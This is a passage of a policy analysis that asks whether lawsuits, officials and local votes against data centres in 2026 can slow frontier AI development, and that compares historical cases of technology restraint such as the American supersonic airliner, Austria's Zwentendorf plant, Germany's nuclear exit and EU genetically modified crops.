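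California's suit of 16 November concerns frontier development more directly. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state says the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If California wins, the court will in effect have set a condition on development, because labs will have a financial reason to test and contain their agents more carefully even without a new statute. Such cases take years, though, and usually end in payments or promises about a product.

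Only one of the prominent suits asks for a halt, and it came from nonprofits, not a state. Public Citizen and other groups sued five AI developers in San Francisco on 12 November to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. To grant the halt, a judge would have to decide that a law about business conduct gives courts the power to end a whole line of research, which seems unlikely.

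### A request from the National Security Agency

Officials can also ask for restraint privately. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. It wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with the agency. Both labs had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and had told the government. Hashim and colleagues wrote that the NSA also urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards.

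In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

The NSA needed no statute to make the request, and it did so without voters' involvement while the bills in Congress were still drafts. The agency was worried about the security of encrypted communications, so its speed is weak evidence of how the government would respond to a public worried about jobs.

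## Can local opposition to data centres slow AI down?

Local opposition has stopped individual data centres, but by the autumn of 2026 it had barely slowed the growth of AI computing. State governments can do more than towns, and in November voters elected several governors who had promised to pause construction. Even if those pauses delayed everything companies plan to build in the states likely to restrict data centres, the world's compute would fall only about two and a half months behind schedule over the following nine months.

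### Permission to build

A data centre needs a series of approvals, each of which gives someone a chance to block it. A town or county has to zone the land, and the site needs water and a connection to the electricity grid. A developer that wants to avoid the queue for the grid by burning gas on site needs an air permit from the state. Most developers also want a tax break, which usually comes from the state legislature.

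Voters can influence nearly all the bodies involved. Georgians elect the five members of their Public Service Commission, which sets the terms on which the main utility supplies data centres. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that Democrats won control of the commission in November for the first time since 1996. In Texas, the Democrats' successful Senate candidate campaigned against a sales tax exemption projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion.

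Voters in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000, went further and removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a planned Meta data centre, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. The data centre would be up to 1.4 gigawatts (GW), and one gigawatt can power about a million American homes. Residents of a small town can threaten their council with a petition, without the millions of dollars a super PAC has to spend to threaten a member of Congress.

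### The votes of 3 November 2026

On the day of the midterms, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures involving data centres, including 21 in Ohio. They favoured tighter limits in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 27 measures that voters approved because they limited data centres or expressed opposition to them. In the other 13, the opponents won by defeating a proposal that would have helped developers. The measures differed a lot in strength:

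- Five were full bans, by the count of Ballotpedia, the election encyclopedia that published Bonatesta's article. Edgewater, Florida, wrote its ban into the city charter.
- Twelve were partial bans. Four Ohio towns, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts.
- A Wisconsin measure requires voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Ballotpedia describes such an initiative in Janesville, where a developer had proposed an $8 billion campus on the site of an old General Motors plant.
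- Several measures in Illinois and one in New Jersey were advisory, so officials may ignore them.

Counts of bans depend on how a ban is defined. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five outright bans in Ohio alone, where Ballotpedia lists three. Bloomberg Economics found at least 17 bans on large data centres, which matches Ballotpedia's combined total of full and partial bans.

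A limit of 25 megawatts is close to a ban on data centres for AI. Stargate Frontier, a site under construction in Texas, will use 1,820 megawatts, more than 70 times as much. A hospital or a bank could still build a data centre for its own servers. Campaigners have proposed a statewide ban in Ohio with the same threshold, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

A charter amendment is among the strongest tools a town has, because the council can't repeal it without another public vote. But the state can often overrule the town. Some of the bans were also precautions in places that no developer had approached.

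The 40 wins out of 41 also exaggerate how one-sided national opinion is. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives. Opponents therefore mostly chose where the votes were held. Still, several of the Ohio bans passed with more than 70% of the vote, and 76% of voters in NBC's exit poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their own community.

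### What the opponents want

Most opponents complain about the data centres and say little about AI models. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people kept bringing up utility bills and data centres. Others worry about water, noise from cooling systems and generators, or the loss of farmland. An organiser in Texas told Ruddock that rural people had noticed that the officials closing their schools for lack of money were giving billions to data centres.

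Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats data centres as a proxy for AI and quotes the Vox headline "Americans don't know how to fight AI. So they're fighting data centers." That is probably true of some opponents. A person who fears for her job can vote on rezoning land for a data centre, but not on OpenAI's next training run.

The motive matters because a developer can settle many of these complaints with money. It can pay for the grid upgrade, choose a cooling system that uses less water, or give nearby households a credit on their electricity bills, as some have started to offer. Amazon and Google have also begun to drop the secrecy agreements that annoyed many towns. If lower bills satisfy the opponents, the data centre costs somewhat more to build, but AI development continues. Someone whose real objection is to AI would not accept the credit. Some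 of the environmental campaigners Mahoney describes would also refuse it, since they want a say in whether polluting facilities get built in their communities at all.

### From towns to states

In June, Chang (2026) reported in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* that towns and counties had passed more than 300 temporary or permanent bans since 2023, most of them in 2026. States were slower to act. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. In July, New York became the most prominent state to impose a moratorium, and by then 14 states had floated similar bans, according to Zafar (2026) in *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide*. Oregon stopped issuing air and water-discharge permits for data centres in October and will not resume until July 2027.

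Texas matters much more than New York or Oregon, because companies plan to build more there than in any other state. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had welcomed the industry. But in August the state began auditing requests to join the grid, and on 21 September Abbott told the environmental regulator to halt data centre permits. He still lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who blamed him for how fast data centres were being built and promised a moratorium until the legislature passed laws to protect Texans.

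*Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity* (Stock and Thornton, 2026) reports that new governors in Ohio, Georgia, Michigan and New Mexico also campaigned on pausing construction. Elite support for data centres in the states was thus much weaker by the end of 2026 than two years earlier, when governors of both parties defended the tax breaks. Abbott's freeze is especially good evidence of public pressure because he imposed it six weeks before an election and it went against his earlier policy.

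The freezes are temporary, though, and the governors-elect promised only pauses. Thomas (2026) notes in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* that most would lift the pause once new rules were in place. Amy Acton, the next governor of Ohio, wants developers to employ union labour, cover all their utility costs and bring their own energy. She hasn't said whether she would impose her moratorium by executive order, and Republicans control both chambers of Ohio's legislature.

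### Delayed projects

Estimates of how much local opposition has held up data centres differ widely. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns, found that they blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many projects as in all of 2025, Brookings reported. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centres, checked local moratoria project by project and found that more than 300 of them would probably delay only three projects. Those three account for 2.3 GW of the 21 GW planned in areas with a moratorium, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*.

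Data Center Watch counts any project that opponents blocked or delayed, including proposals that a company may have moved to another county, whereas SemiAnalysis asks whether capacity will come online later than it otherwise would have. Most projects avoided delay because they already had their permits or didn't need the affected one until the pause was over. SemiAnalysis has customers in the industry and has long argued that sceptics underestimate the boom, but its method is better for judging the effect on AI.

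Its estimate leaves out the Texas freeze, which is a big omission. Two days before the election, the same firm published *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, in which Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) call a long freeze in Texas the biggest risk to their forecast. They think 2027 is largely safe, because builders have already started on about three quarters of the capacity due that year in the top 20 states. They expect the country to add 62 GW in 2028. Builders haven't started on most of that capacity, and nearly 30% of the 62 GW is in Texas.

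### The fall in technology shares

Investors took the election results seriously, but only after a day's delay. *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) reports that shares rose on the Wednesday after the vote. On Thursday the Nasdaq composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 5.5% and the broader S&P 500 fell 4.4%, their worst day since April 2025. The Nasdaq regained only about a fifth of its loss on Friday, based on figures in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026).

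Nam (2026) reported in *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* that investors also feared what a Democratic Congress would do to AI companies, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of the data centre votes alone.

Shares in chip makers fell further than shares in the companies that buy their chips. By midday on Thursday, Micron and AMD were down about 14% and Nvidia 8%, but Meta had lost only 3.4% and Microsoft 2.8%, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*. Investors seem to have expected slower construction, which hurts suppliers most, rather than a collapse in the business of selling AI. Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology, estimated that at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States would disappear, but he still expected the big companies to invest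 more than $1 trillion in 2027. Anthropic's record share sale went ahead two weeks after the fall.

Lindblom's theory of the market as a prison predicts that officials who see such a fall will back down. Most of the new governors take office in January, so it is too early to tell.

### How far behind would AI fall?

After the election, the investment bank Goldman Sachs said that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity, as Stanciuc reported. Thomas used a different database and estimated that 41% of planned capacity is in nine states whose governor or governor-elect backs a pause.

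Suppose that all of the 45% really stopped, that the world's AI computing capacity would otherwise double every nine months, and that three quarters of the additions would be in the United States. That share is close to SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2027, which is about 38 GW in the United States out of just over 50 GW worldwide.

If today's capacity is 1, it would reach 2 in nine months without restrictions. The restrictions delay 0.75 × 0.45 ≈ 0.34 of that increase, so capacity reaches only 1.66. Without restrictions, it would have reached 1.66 after 9 × log₂(1.66) ≈ 6.6 months, so after nine months it is about 2.4 months behind.

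The same calculation works for less drastic assumptions:

| What stops | Share of US additions | Lag after nine months |
|---|---|---|
| The three projects SemiAnalysis expects local moratoria to delay, if all were due in 2027 | 6% | About 9 days |
| Ives's low estimate of lost sites | 10% | About 2 weeks |
| Everything due in Texas in 2028 | 30% | About 1.5 months |
| Everything in Goldman's states | 45% | About 2.4 months |

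If the restrictions stayed equally severe, the lag would grow by the same amount every nine months, and capacity would take a little over a year to double, which would be a real slowdown. If the states lifted the restrictions, companies could finish the delayed buildings and make up much of the delay.

The last row is almost certainly too high. It counts buildings already under construction as stopped, although the governors' promises apply to new ones. It also takes a share of all plans, and companies announce far more than they build. Thomas's figures imply a national pipeline of about 387 GW, more than six times what SemiAnalysis expects the country to add in 2028. Many of those projects would have failed or waited for years even without local opposition.

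The calculation also covers only compute, not how capable the models are. A lab that runs short of compute could raise prices or limit how much customers use its models, and keep the chips it needs for training. Local opposition might then make AI more expensive for customers before it delayed a frontier model by a week. But labs need income from customers to pay for training, so they could not do this for long.

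### Ways round, and other bottlenecks

A company that can't build in one state has several alternatives, all with drawbacks. One is to move to another state. About 41% of planned capacity is in states whose governors have promised neither a pause nor changes to tax breaks and other rules. But a new site needs its own land, power and permits, and a developer that moves loses its place in the queue at the old site.

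Companies can also build abroad. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said after the election that construction in the United States was "going to be harder" and that every large cloud company was now thinking about going elsewhere. The five-gigawatt campus agreed for Abu Dhabi shows that the Gulf states want the business, though it equals only about a tenth of the capacity SemiAnalysis expects the world to add in 2027. Korolov (2026) reported in August, in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, that some foreign governments have moratoria too. Moving abroad would deprive a Texan town of its say over a project, but it also makes a company more dependent on Washington, which controls the export of the most advanced chips. That would give more influence to a president who wanted to slow AI down.

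The easiest way for companies to get around local opposition may be to upgrade the data centres they already have. Newer chips do more computing per unit of electricity, so a company can add compute by replacing old chips, without needing a larger grid connection or a zoning board's approval. If a new generation did twice as much work per watt, refitting a one-gigawatt site would add as much compute as building a second site with the old chips.

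Other shortages limit what opposition can achieve, because a data centre can't open until it has everything it needs. A one-year pause in zoning doesn't delay a site that must wait two years for a grid connection, provided the site gets its permit in the second year. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, list power, labour, equipment and capital among the industry's constraints, and think chips could become the main one in 2027 or 2028. If so, some buildings would have stood partly empty anyway, and stopping them would reduce the world's compute only slightly. In spring 2026, a claim spread widely that half of the American capacity due that year would be cancelled or delayed. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces the claim to an article about a shortage of Chinese electrical parts.

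But opposition and shortages can also reinforce each other. Developers have been building their own gas plants because the wait to connect to the grid is long, and those plants need air permits from offices that usually answer to the governor. The Texas freeze covers both grid connections and air permits, so a developer that can't connect to the grid can't build its own gas plant instead. A town's ban on a data centre rarely has this much effect.

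### Restraint or relocation?

Up to the election, local refusal mostly changed where companies built and what they paid. That could change if enough places refuse at once. A developer can make ten willing counties compete for a project, but if only two are willing, it has to accept their terms. Refusal also spreads, because residents learn from their neighbours. Conserve Ohio, a group with supporters in both parties, backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages in November, and all ten passed.

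Even then, AI development would slow rather than stop, because labs could keep training models in existing data centres. Local votes are also a crude way to make AI safer, since a town can't tell a building that will train a frontier model from one that will store photographs, and it has no say over how a lab tests its models. But a lasting shortage of compute would give safety researchers and legislators more time, whatever voters' reasons for opposing data centres.

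Texas will be the first serious test. Its grid operator aims to finish the audit by 10 December, and Abbott could reopen permitting before he leaves office in January. If he doesn't, the freeze could last until new laws take effect. Barkin and colleagues estimate that it would then last close to a year, five to nine months longer than if it ended in December. Republicans hold 19 of the 31 seats in the state senate, so Hinojosa needs a deal with them to pass those laws, and permits could stay frozen without one.

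## Which technologies were stopped although powerful interests wanted them?

Opponents have stopped several technologies that governments and large companies wanted. The US Congress ended funding for a supersonic airliner in 1971. Austrians voted in 1978 against switching on a finished nuclear plant, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. The European Union (EU) stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998, and its farmers still grow very few. In all four cases the technology started with broad elite support, so an elite consensus does not always decide the outcome. But part of the elite had changed sides by the time the opponents won, and we can't judge the public's influence without knowing who caused that change. Because all four cases ended in restraint, they can help explain how restraint happens but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

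### The American supersonic airliner

In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to developing a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that flies faster than sound. Britain and France were already working on Concorde, and Pan American World Airways had taken options on six. According to *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), a 1970s case history put online by Princeton University, the first advocates were the aircraft industry, the federal aviation agencies and the Air Force. Officials seemed to realise that the plane was premature and might make flying less economical, but they saw no way to avoid international competition. The government's share of the development costs rose from 75% to 90%, according to *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (Bell, 1974). By 1971 the project had cost nearly $1 billion.

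The plane's most obvious defect was its sonic boom, a shock wave that people hear as an explosion along a strip tens of miles wide beneath the route. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) subjected the 300,000 residents of Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. At the end, 73% of those polled thought they could learn to live with the booms, but more than 15,000 people had complained. The SST's booms would have been stronger than those in the test, because Boeing's design grew to more than twice the weight Kennedy had proposed. An official told The New York Times, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom."

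William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, started the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in March 1967 and ran it from home in the evenings and at weekends. It grew to about 4,000 members. He sent newspapers maps of the areas that would hear regular booms, and his handbook on the supersonic transport (SST) sold more than 100,000 copies. In 1970, an engineer named Laurence Moss used money from a wealthy schoolteacher to bring the plane's opponents together in the Coalition Against the SST. The coalition helped to persuade economists as far apart politically as Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith to publish statements against the plane.

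The project needed new money from Congress almost every year, which gave opponents repeated chances to stop it, but for years they lost badly. Warren Magnuson, a senator from Boeing's home state of Washington, could reward or punish colleagues through the committees he controlled. After a vote in 1967, he boasted that he could have taken half of the other side's nineteen votes if he had needed them. President Nixon ordered two reviews in 1969. Both were unfavourable, and one recommended ending the contracts, but Nixon carried on and his administration tried to keep the reports confidential. That December, the Senate voted 58 to 22 to keep funding the project.

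Over the next year, the first Earth Day drew attention to the environment, and campaigners made the supersonic transport (SST) an issue in the congressional elections. The Senate then voted 52 to 41 to cut off its funding. Unions and manufacturers fought back with newspaper advertisements promising 150,000 jobs, and Nixon personally lobbied undecided senators until the last moment, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST*. But in March 1971 the House voted against the plane by 215 to 204 and the Senate by 51 to 46. A new House rule that put members' names on record had helped the opponents because, as Bell explains, members could no longer quietly vote for the SST while telling voters they were against it or neutral. The House tried to revive the project in May, but the Senate refused by 58 to 37.

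Suisman argues in *The Great Boomdoggle* that the sonic boom was the key to the SST's defeat. But when Bell sent questionnaires to nearly 400 members of Congress in 1974, most of those who replied that they had turned against the SST gave its cost as the reason or said there were better uses for the money. Politicians may prefer to remember a decision as prudent rather than as a response to pressure. Bell concluded that neither cost nor the environment would have been enough alone, and he is probably right, since doubts about the cost had not moved the Senate in 1969. Burt Talcott, a Californian who voted against the plane on budget grounds, still believed that "we cannot stop man in his quest for speed and progress".

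The public helped stop the SST. Nixon's reviewers had told him what was wrong with the plane, but their advice changed nothing until the SST became an election issue. However, opponents only had to stop Congress from funding it. Private investors could have finished the plane, but none did, because it would probably have lost money. Frontier AI labs have eager investors, so Congress could not stop them by withholding public funds.

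The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land in the early 1970s. The ban was still in force more than 50 years later, in August 2026, when the comment period closed on a proposal to replace it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). AIN (2026) reported that engineers think a plane can now fly in a way that bends the sonic boom back up into the atmosphere, and that the FAA aims to finish its new rules by mid-2027.

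Cancelling its supersonic airliner did the United States little harm. HistoryLink reports 7,500 layoffs after the cancellation, but Boeing had already cut 46,000 jobs in Seattle since 1968, largely because airlines could not afford its other planes. The supersonic market was not worth winning either. Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only the British and French national airlines bought it, and it never earned back its development costs.

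### Austria's finished nuclear plant

The conservative People's Party approved Austria's first nuclear power plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, in 1969. The Social Democrats, who took office the following year under Bruno Kreisky, also supported it. So did the unions, industry and the chamber of commerce, according to *Before the referendum* on the plant's website. Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* describes a consensus that hardly anyone questioned until the mid-1970s. More than half of the people living near the site favoured the plant, and over 30% were indifferent.

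Austria's first opponents of nuclear power were mostly conservative nature lovers, and the left joined them later. In Vorarlberg, in the far west of the country, about 20,000 people demonstrated against a plant that Switzerland was planning just across the border, and the main regional newspaper strongly supported them. The government assumed that people objected because they did not know enough, so in 1976 it arranged public debates with experts around the country. Opponents filled the halls and challenged the experts, and the national media reported it. In January 1978 activists uncovered a plan to deliver the reactor fuel secretly, and the authorities had to fly it in by helicopter amid protests.

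Kreisky had enough votes in parliament to open the plant, but he wanted the People's Party to share the responsibility. Its leader, Josef Taus, broke off talks in the summer of 1978. He still favoured nuclear power in principle but said the safety questions had not been settled. Bayer thinks he was copying the Swedish opposition, which had won an election in 1976 after campaigning on nuclear power. Kreisky then called a referendum, which he expected to win. State-owned utilities spent 30 million schillings (about $2 million) on the Yes campaign, and industry and other supporters spent tens of millions more, according to Nuclear Heritage Network's *Anti-nuclear Movement in Austria*, an activist source. The plant was ready to start, and the strongest argument for opening it was the money already spent, the campaign group PLAGE recalls in *The unique features about the Austrian people's No to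 Zwentendorf NPP*.

On 5 November 1978, 50.5% voted No on a turnout of 64%. The margin was about 30,000 votes, so the result would have been different if 15,000 people had switched sides. Shortly before the vote, Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote No whatever they thought of reactors. Bayer puts more weight on the People's Party's failure to tell its supporters to vote Yes, because many people in its strongholds stayed at home. The margin was so small that several explanations can be true at once, and the early protests in Vorarlberg must also have helped, since 84.4% of voters there said No.

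Parliament unanimously banned nuclear power that December. In 1980, however, the unions led a fairly successful petition to reverse the ban, and polls moved in favour of opening the plant. The Social Democrats failed to arrange a second referendum in March 1985. The owners then agreed to liquidate the company, after total costs of 14 billion schillings (about €1 billion), according to Zwentendorf's *After the referendum*. The Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 ended the remaining debate, and Austria still has no nuclear power 48 years after the vote.

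*The nuclear power referendum in Austria* (Pelinka, 1983) emphasises that the result defeated the governing party, private enterprise and organised labour together. The result also weakens the common argument that sunk costs protect a project. *American Heritage* suggests that the SST might have survived if the government had already put more money and jobs into it, yet Austrians rejected a completed nuclear plant.

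The vote does not show that the public can beat parties that remain united. If Taus had stayed with Kreisky, parliament would probably have opened the plant without a referendum. But Taus stood to gain from changing sides only because protesters had made nuclear power controversial. Kreisky could have used his majority but didn't, because he feared taking the blame alone. Neither man would have had much reason to act this way if voters had been indifferent.

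### Germany leaves nuclear power twice

In 1975 more than 28,000 protesters occupied the site of a planned nuclear reactor at Wyhl, in south-west Germany, and the state never built it. The Greens grew partly out of such protests and entered the national government in 1998 as the junior partner of the Social Democrats. Their environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, pushed through Germany's first nuclear phase-out law in 2002 (DW, *Germany shuts down its last nuclear power stations*). It gave each reactor a fixed amount of electricity to produce before closing, based on an average working life of 32 years. The utilities had accepted these terms in negotiations, partly because they could keep running reactors they had already paid for.

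Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats and the Free Democrats, who both supported nuclear energy, won the 2009 election and undid the compromise by postponing the exit to the 2030s, according to the Polish research institute OSW. In the summer of 2010, about 40 prominent people, many of them company executives, signed newspaper advertisements calling for longer use of nuclear power. Parliament passed the extension that autumn. The extra years were worth tens of billions of euros to the four companies that owned the reactors.

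On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. Three days later Merkel suspended the extension of reactor lifetimes and took the oldest reactors off the grid. At the end of the month her party lost Baden-Württemberg, a rich state it had governed for nearly 60 years, to a coalition led by the Greens. An ethics commission she had appointed concluded that Germany could leave nuclear power within a decade, according to BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety. Parliament approved the phase-out by a large majority on 30 June. Eight reactors never restarted, and the other nine were to close in stages by the end of 2022.

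Germany completed its second nuclear exit despite an energy crisis. After Russia invaded Ukraine and cut gas supplies, the Free Democrats wanted to run the last three reactors well into 2024, while the Greens reluctantly offered to keep two on standby until April 2023. Chancellor Olaf Scholz settled the dispute by ordering all three to run until 15 April 2023, as DW's *Germany and nuclear power* describes. They closed that day, only three and a half months later than planned.

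In 2021 the German government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation for the nuclear exit, after the constitutional court had ruled that they were entitled to some. Replacing nuclear power partly with coal had a larger cost, which the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha first estimated at about $12 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. People who want to restrain a dangerous technology have to consider what will replace it, and German campaigners arguably did not do so carefully enough.

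Of the four cases, Germany is the weakest example of voters defeating a united elite. By June 2011 nearly every party wanted to leave nuclear power, so policy still followed elite consensus, although the governing coalition had agreed on the opposite eight months earlier. Fukushima made keeping the reactors a greater risk to Merkel's career, although it did not make the reactors themselves more dangerous. The accident was not enough by itself, since France kept its reactors. Germany also had a party that had opposed nuclear power for 30 years and an exit plan that parliament could quickly restore.

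Supporters of restraint on AI can learn from both exits. The 2002 law lasted eight years before a new majority weakened it, so one legislative victory may not be enough. After a serious AI accident, politicians would probably turn to a bill that already existed.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In the 1990s, companies including the American firm Monsanto and the Swiss firm Novartis wanted to sell genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe. The US government, the European Commission and several national governments supported them. In January 1997 the Commission approved a Novartis maize even though most member states objected. Monsanto spent about £1 million on advertisements in Britain in 1998 to win public support, but its own polling, which leaked that autumn, showed that support was collapsing.

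American soya that mixed GM and ordinary beans reached Britain in autumn 1996. That March, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, ministers had admitted that mad cow disease could probably infect people. Many shoppers therefore did not believe the same kinds of officials about GM food, and because the beans were mixed, they had no way to avoid it. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned against the imports, activists destroyed trial fields, and campaigners put pressure on supermarkets. By the end of 1999 the big British chains had removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products, because they had little to gain from selling food their customers distrusted.

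European governments could stop new GM crops without passing a law, because companies needed EU approval to sell them. Approvals stopped after October 1998. In June 1999 France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg announced that they would block new ones until the EU had rules on labelling and on tracing GM ingredients. Together they held 30 of the member states' 87 votes, and 26 were enough to prevent a decision. When ministers were deadlocked, the Commission could legally approve crops by itself, as it had with the Novartis maize, but for more than five years it did not dare to.

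The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 about Europe's restrictions on genetically modified (GM) crops. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that Europe had unduly delayed its approvals and that six countries had banned particular crops without a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe. By then the EU had adopted its labelling rules and resumed approvals, mostly for imports. European farmers still planted almost no GM crops, and in 2015 the EU allowed its members to forbid them on their own land, which 17 of the 28 did. Farmers in the EU grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mainly in Spain.

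Europe has loosened its rules for newer techniques. Gene editing can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from an unrelated species, but in 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants fell under the strict GM law. In 2026 the member states and the European Parliament approved a separate regulation. It treats plants in its first category as equivalent to conventional varieties once national authorities have verified their status, as ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026) explains. A coalition of 30 farming and food organisations welcomed the vote, according to Euroseeds' *Coalition of 30 agri-food organisations welcomes adoption of EU NGT Regulation* (2026). The new rules apply after a two-year implementation period, OFI Magazine's *European Parliament passes landmark new genomic techniques regulation* reported.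 Older GM crops remain under the strict rules, so Europe's refusal of them has lasted 28 years.

The economic cost of Europe's restraint on GM crops is hard to measure. European farmers gave up some yield and savings on pesticides, and the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States in 2012. Most consumers noticed nothing, because conventional food remained plentiful. European livestock eat millions of tonnes of imported GM soya every year. Europe's restraint covers farming and most supermarket food, but not animal feed, where a ban would have raised meat prices.

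Europe's rejection of GM crops is the best evidence that a region can refuse a technology its main trading partner has adopted. American farmers planted the crops widely and the US government won a legal challenge, but Europeans still did not grow them. However, the EU had a huge market of its own, and elites were divided from early on. Governments disagreed with each other, and supermarkets opposed the seed companies because they wanted to keep their customers. AI has no clear equivalent of the supermarkets yet. A bank or a hospital chain might refuse to buy a model that its customers distrusted, but so far most large companies have kept adopting AI despite its unpopularity.

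### CFCs and human cloning

Two other examples of restraint are weaker tests because the opponents did not have to defeat a determined industry. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted regulation for about a decade but supported international limits in 1986, when substitutes looked likely. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later.

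CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and a ban would create a market for more expensive substitutes that the company was well placed to make. The Montreal Protocol led to an almost complete worldwide phase-out, which none of the four main cases achieved, but it shows what governments can do once the leading company expects to profit from a ban. A frontier lab would have nothing comparable to sell if governments halted the development of more capable models. It could keep selling its existing models, but rivals would soon catch up with them.

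Human reproductive cloning had hardly any powerful backers. In 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the only lamb from 277 cloning attempts, and dozens of countries then banned the cloning of babies. Few companies or investors objected, since the technique was dangerous and almost nobody wanted to buy it.

Nearly every politician in the United States opposed cloning babies, but the country never passed a federal ban. The House approved one in 2001 and again in 2003, but it would also have outlawed cloning embryos for medical research, which scientists, patients' groups and biotechnology companies wanted. The Senate did not pass the bill. This fits the theory that organised interests prevail, because Congress could not ban the only part of cloning that had influential supporters. Similarly, if a bill to ban superintelligence defines it broadly enough to cover systems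 that hospitals and drug companies want, they will have a reason to fight a bill they might otherwise have ignored.

### Who had to say yes

In three of the four main cases, the technology needed further approval to go ahead, so deadlock helped its opponents. Congress had to vote more money for the SST, Austria had to authorise the start of its reactor, and the EU had to license each crop. German reactors already had permission to run, so their opponents needed a new law. They succeeded only with an anti-nuclear party in government, a nuclear disaster abroad and billions of euros in compensation.

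| Technology | What happened if officials did nothing | Whose support broke | How long the restraint has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| American SST | The money ran out | Government reviewers, then senators | Since 1971 |
| Zwentendorf | The plant stayed off | The People's Party | Since 1978 |
| German reactors | They kept running | Merkel's government | Since 2011, complete in 2023 |
| GM crops in the EU | New crops stayed out | Several governments and the supermarkets | Since 1998, with looser rules for some edited plants on the way |

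Building a new data centre is more like opening Zwentendorf, because companies have to win every decision and opponents can win by causing delay. Training an AI model is more like running a German reactor. A licensing law such as the MONITOR Act would make releasing a frontier model more like opening Zwentendorf too.

None of the cases shows the public beating elites who stayed united to the end. This partly supports the claim that elite consensus is decisive, but that consensus was weaker than it looked. Nixon's reviewers doubted the SST before Congress turned against it, and public pressure gave their doubts political weight. In Austria and Germany, politicians abandoned nuclear power when they saw that the issue could win or lose them votes. Voters needed to persuade enough of the politicians on whom Boeing and the utilities depended, not the companies themselves.

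Giving up these technologies was also easier than giving up more capable AI would be. Passengers could still take an ordinary jet, and Austrians could get electricity from elsewhere. Few people would ever have flown on an SST, whereas more than a billion use AI and many of their employers expect it to improve. The harm that worried campaigners was also mostly local. A sonic boom over Kansas could come only from a plane over Kansas, so Americans could protect themselves from it while Concorde kept flying, but they could not do the same with a dangerous AI model built in another country.

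## Which technologies went ahead despite opposition, and what made the difference?

Opponents failed to stop nuclear power in France, nuclear weapons in the United States, genetically modified (GM) crops on American farms, and textile machinery in England. French reactors, American GM crops and English machines could go ahead unless someone in power stopped them, and nobody in power wanted to. The survival of nuclear weapons is harder to explain, because Congress had to fund them every year and could have refused, as it did with the supersonic airliner. Most of these opponents still won smaller victories, such as the cancellation of one plant or a treaty on one class of missile.

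### France's nuclear programme

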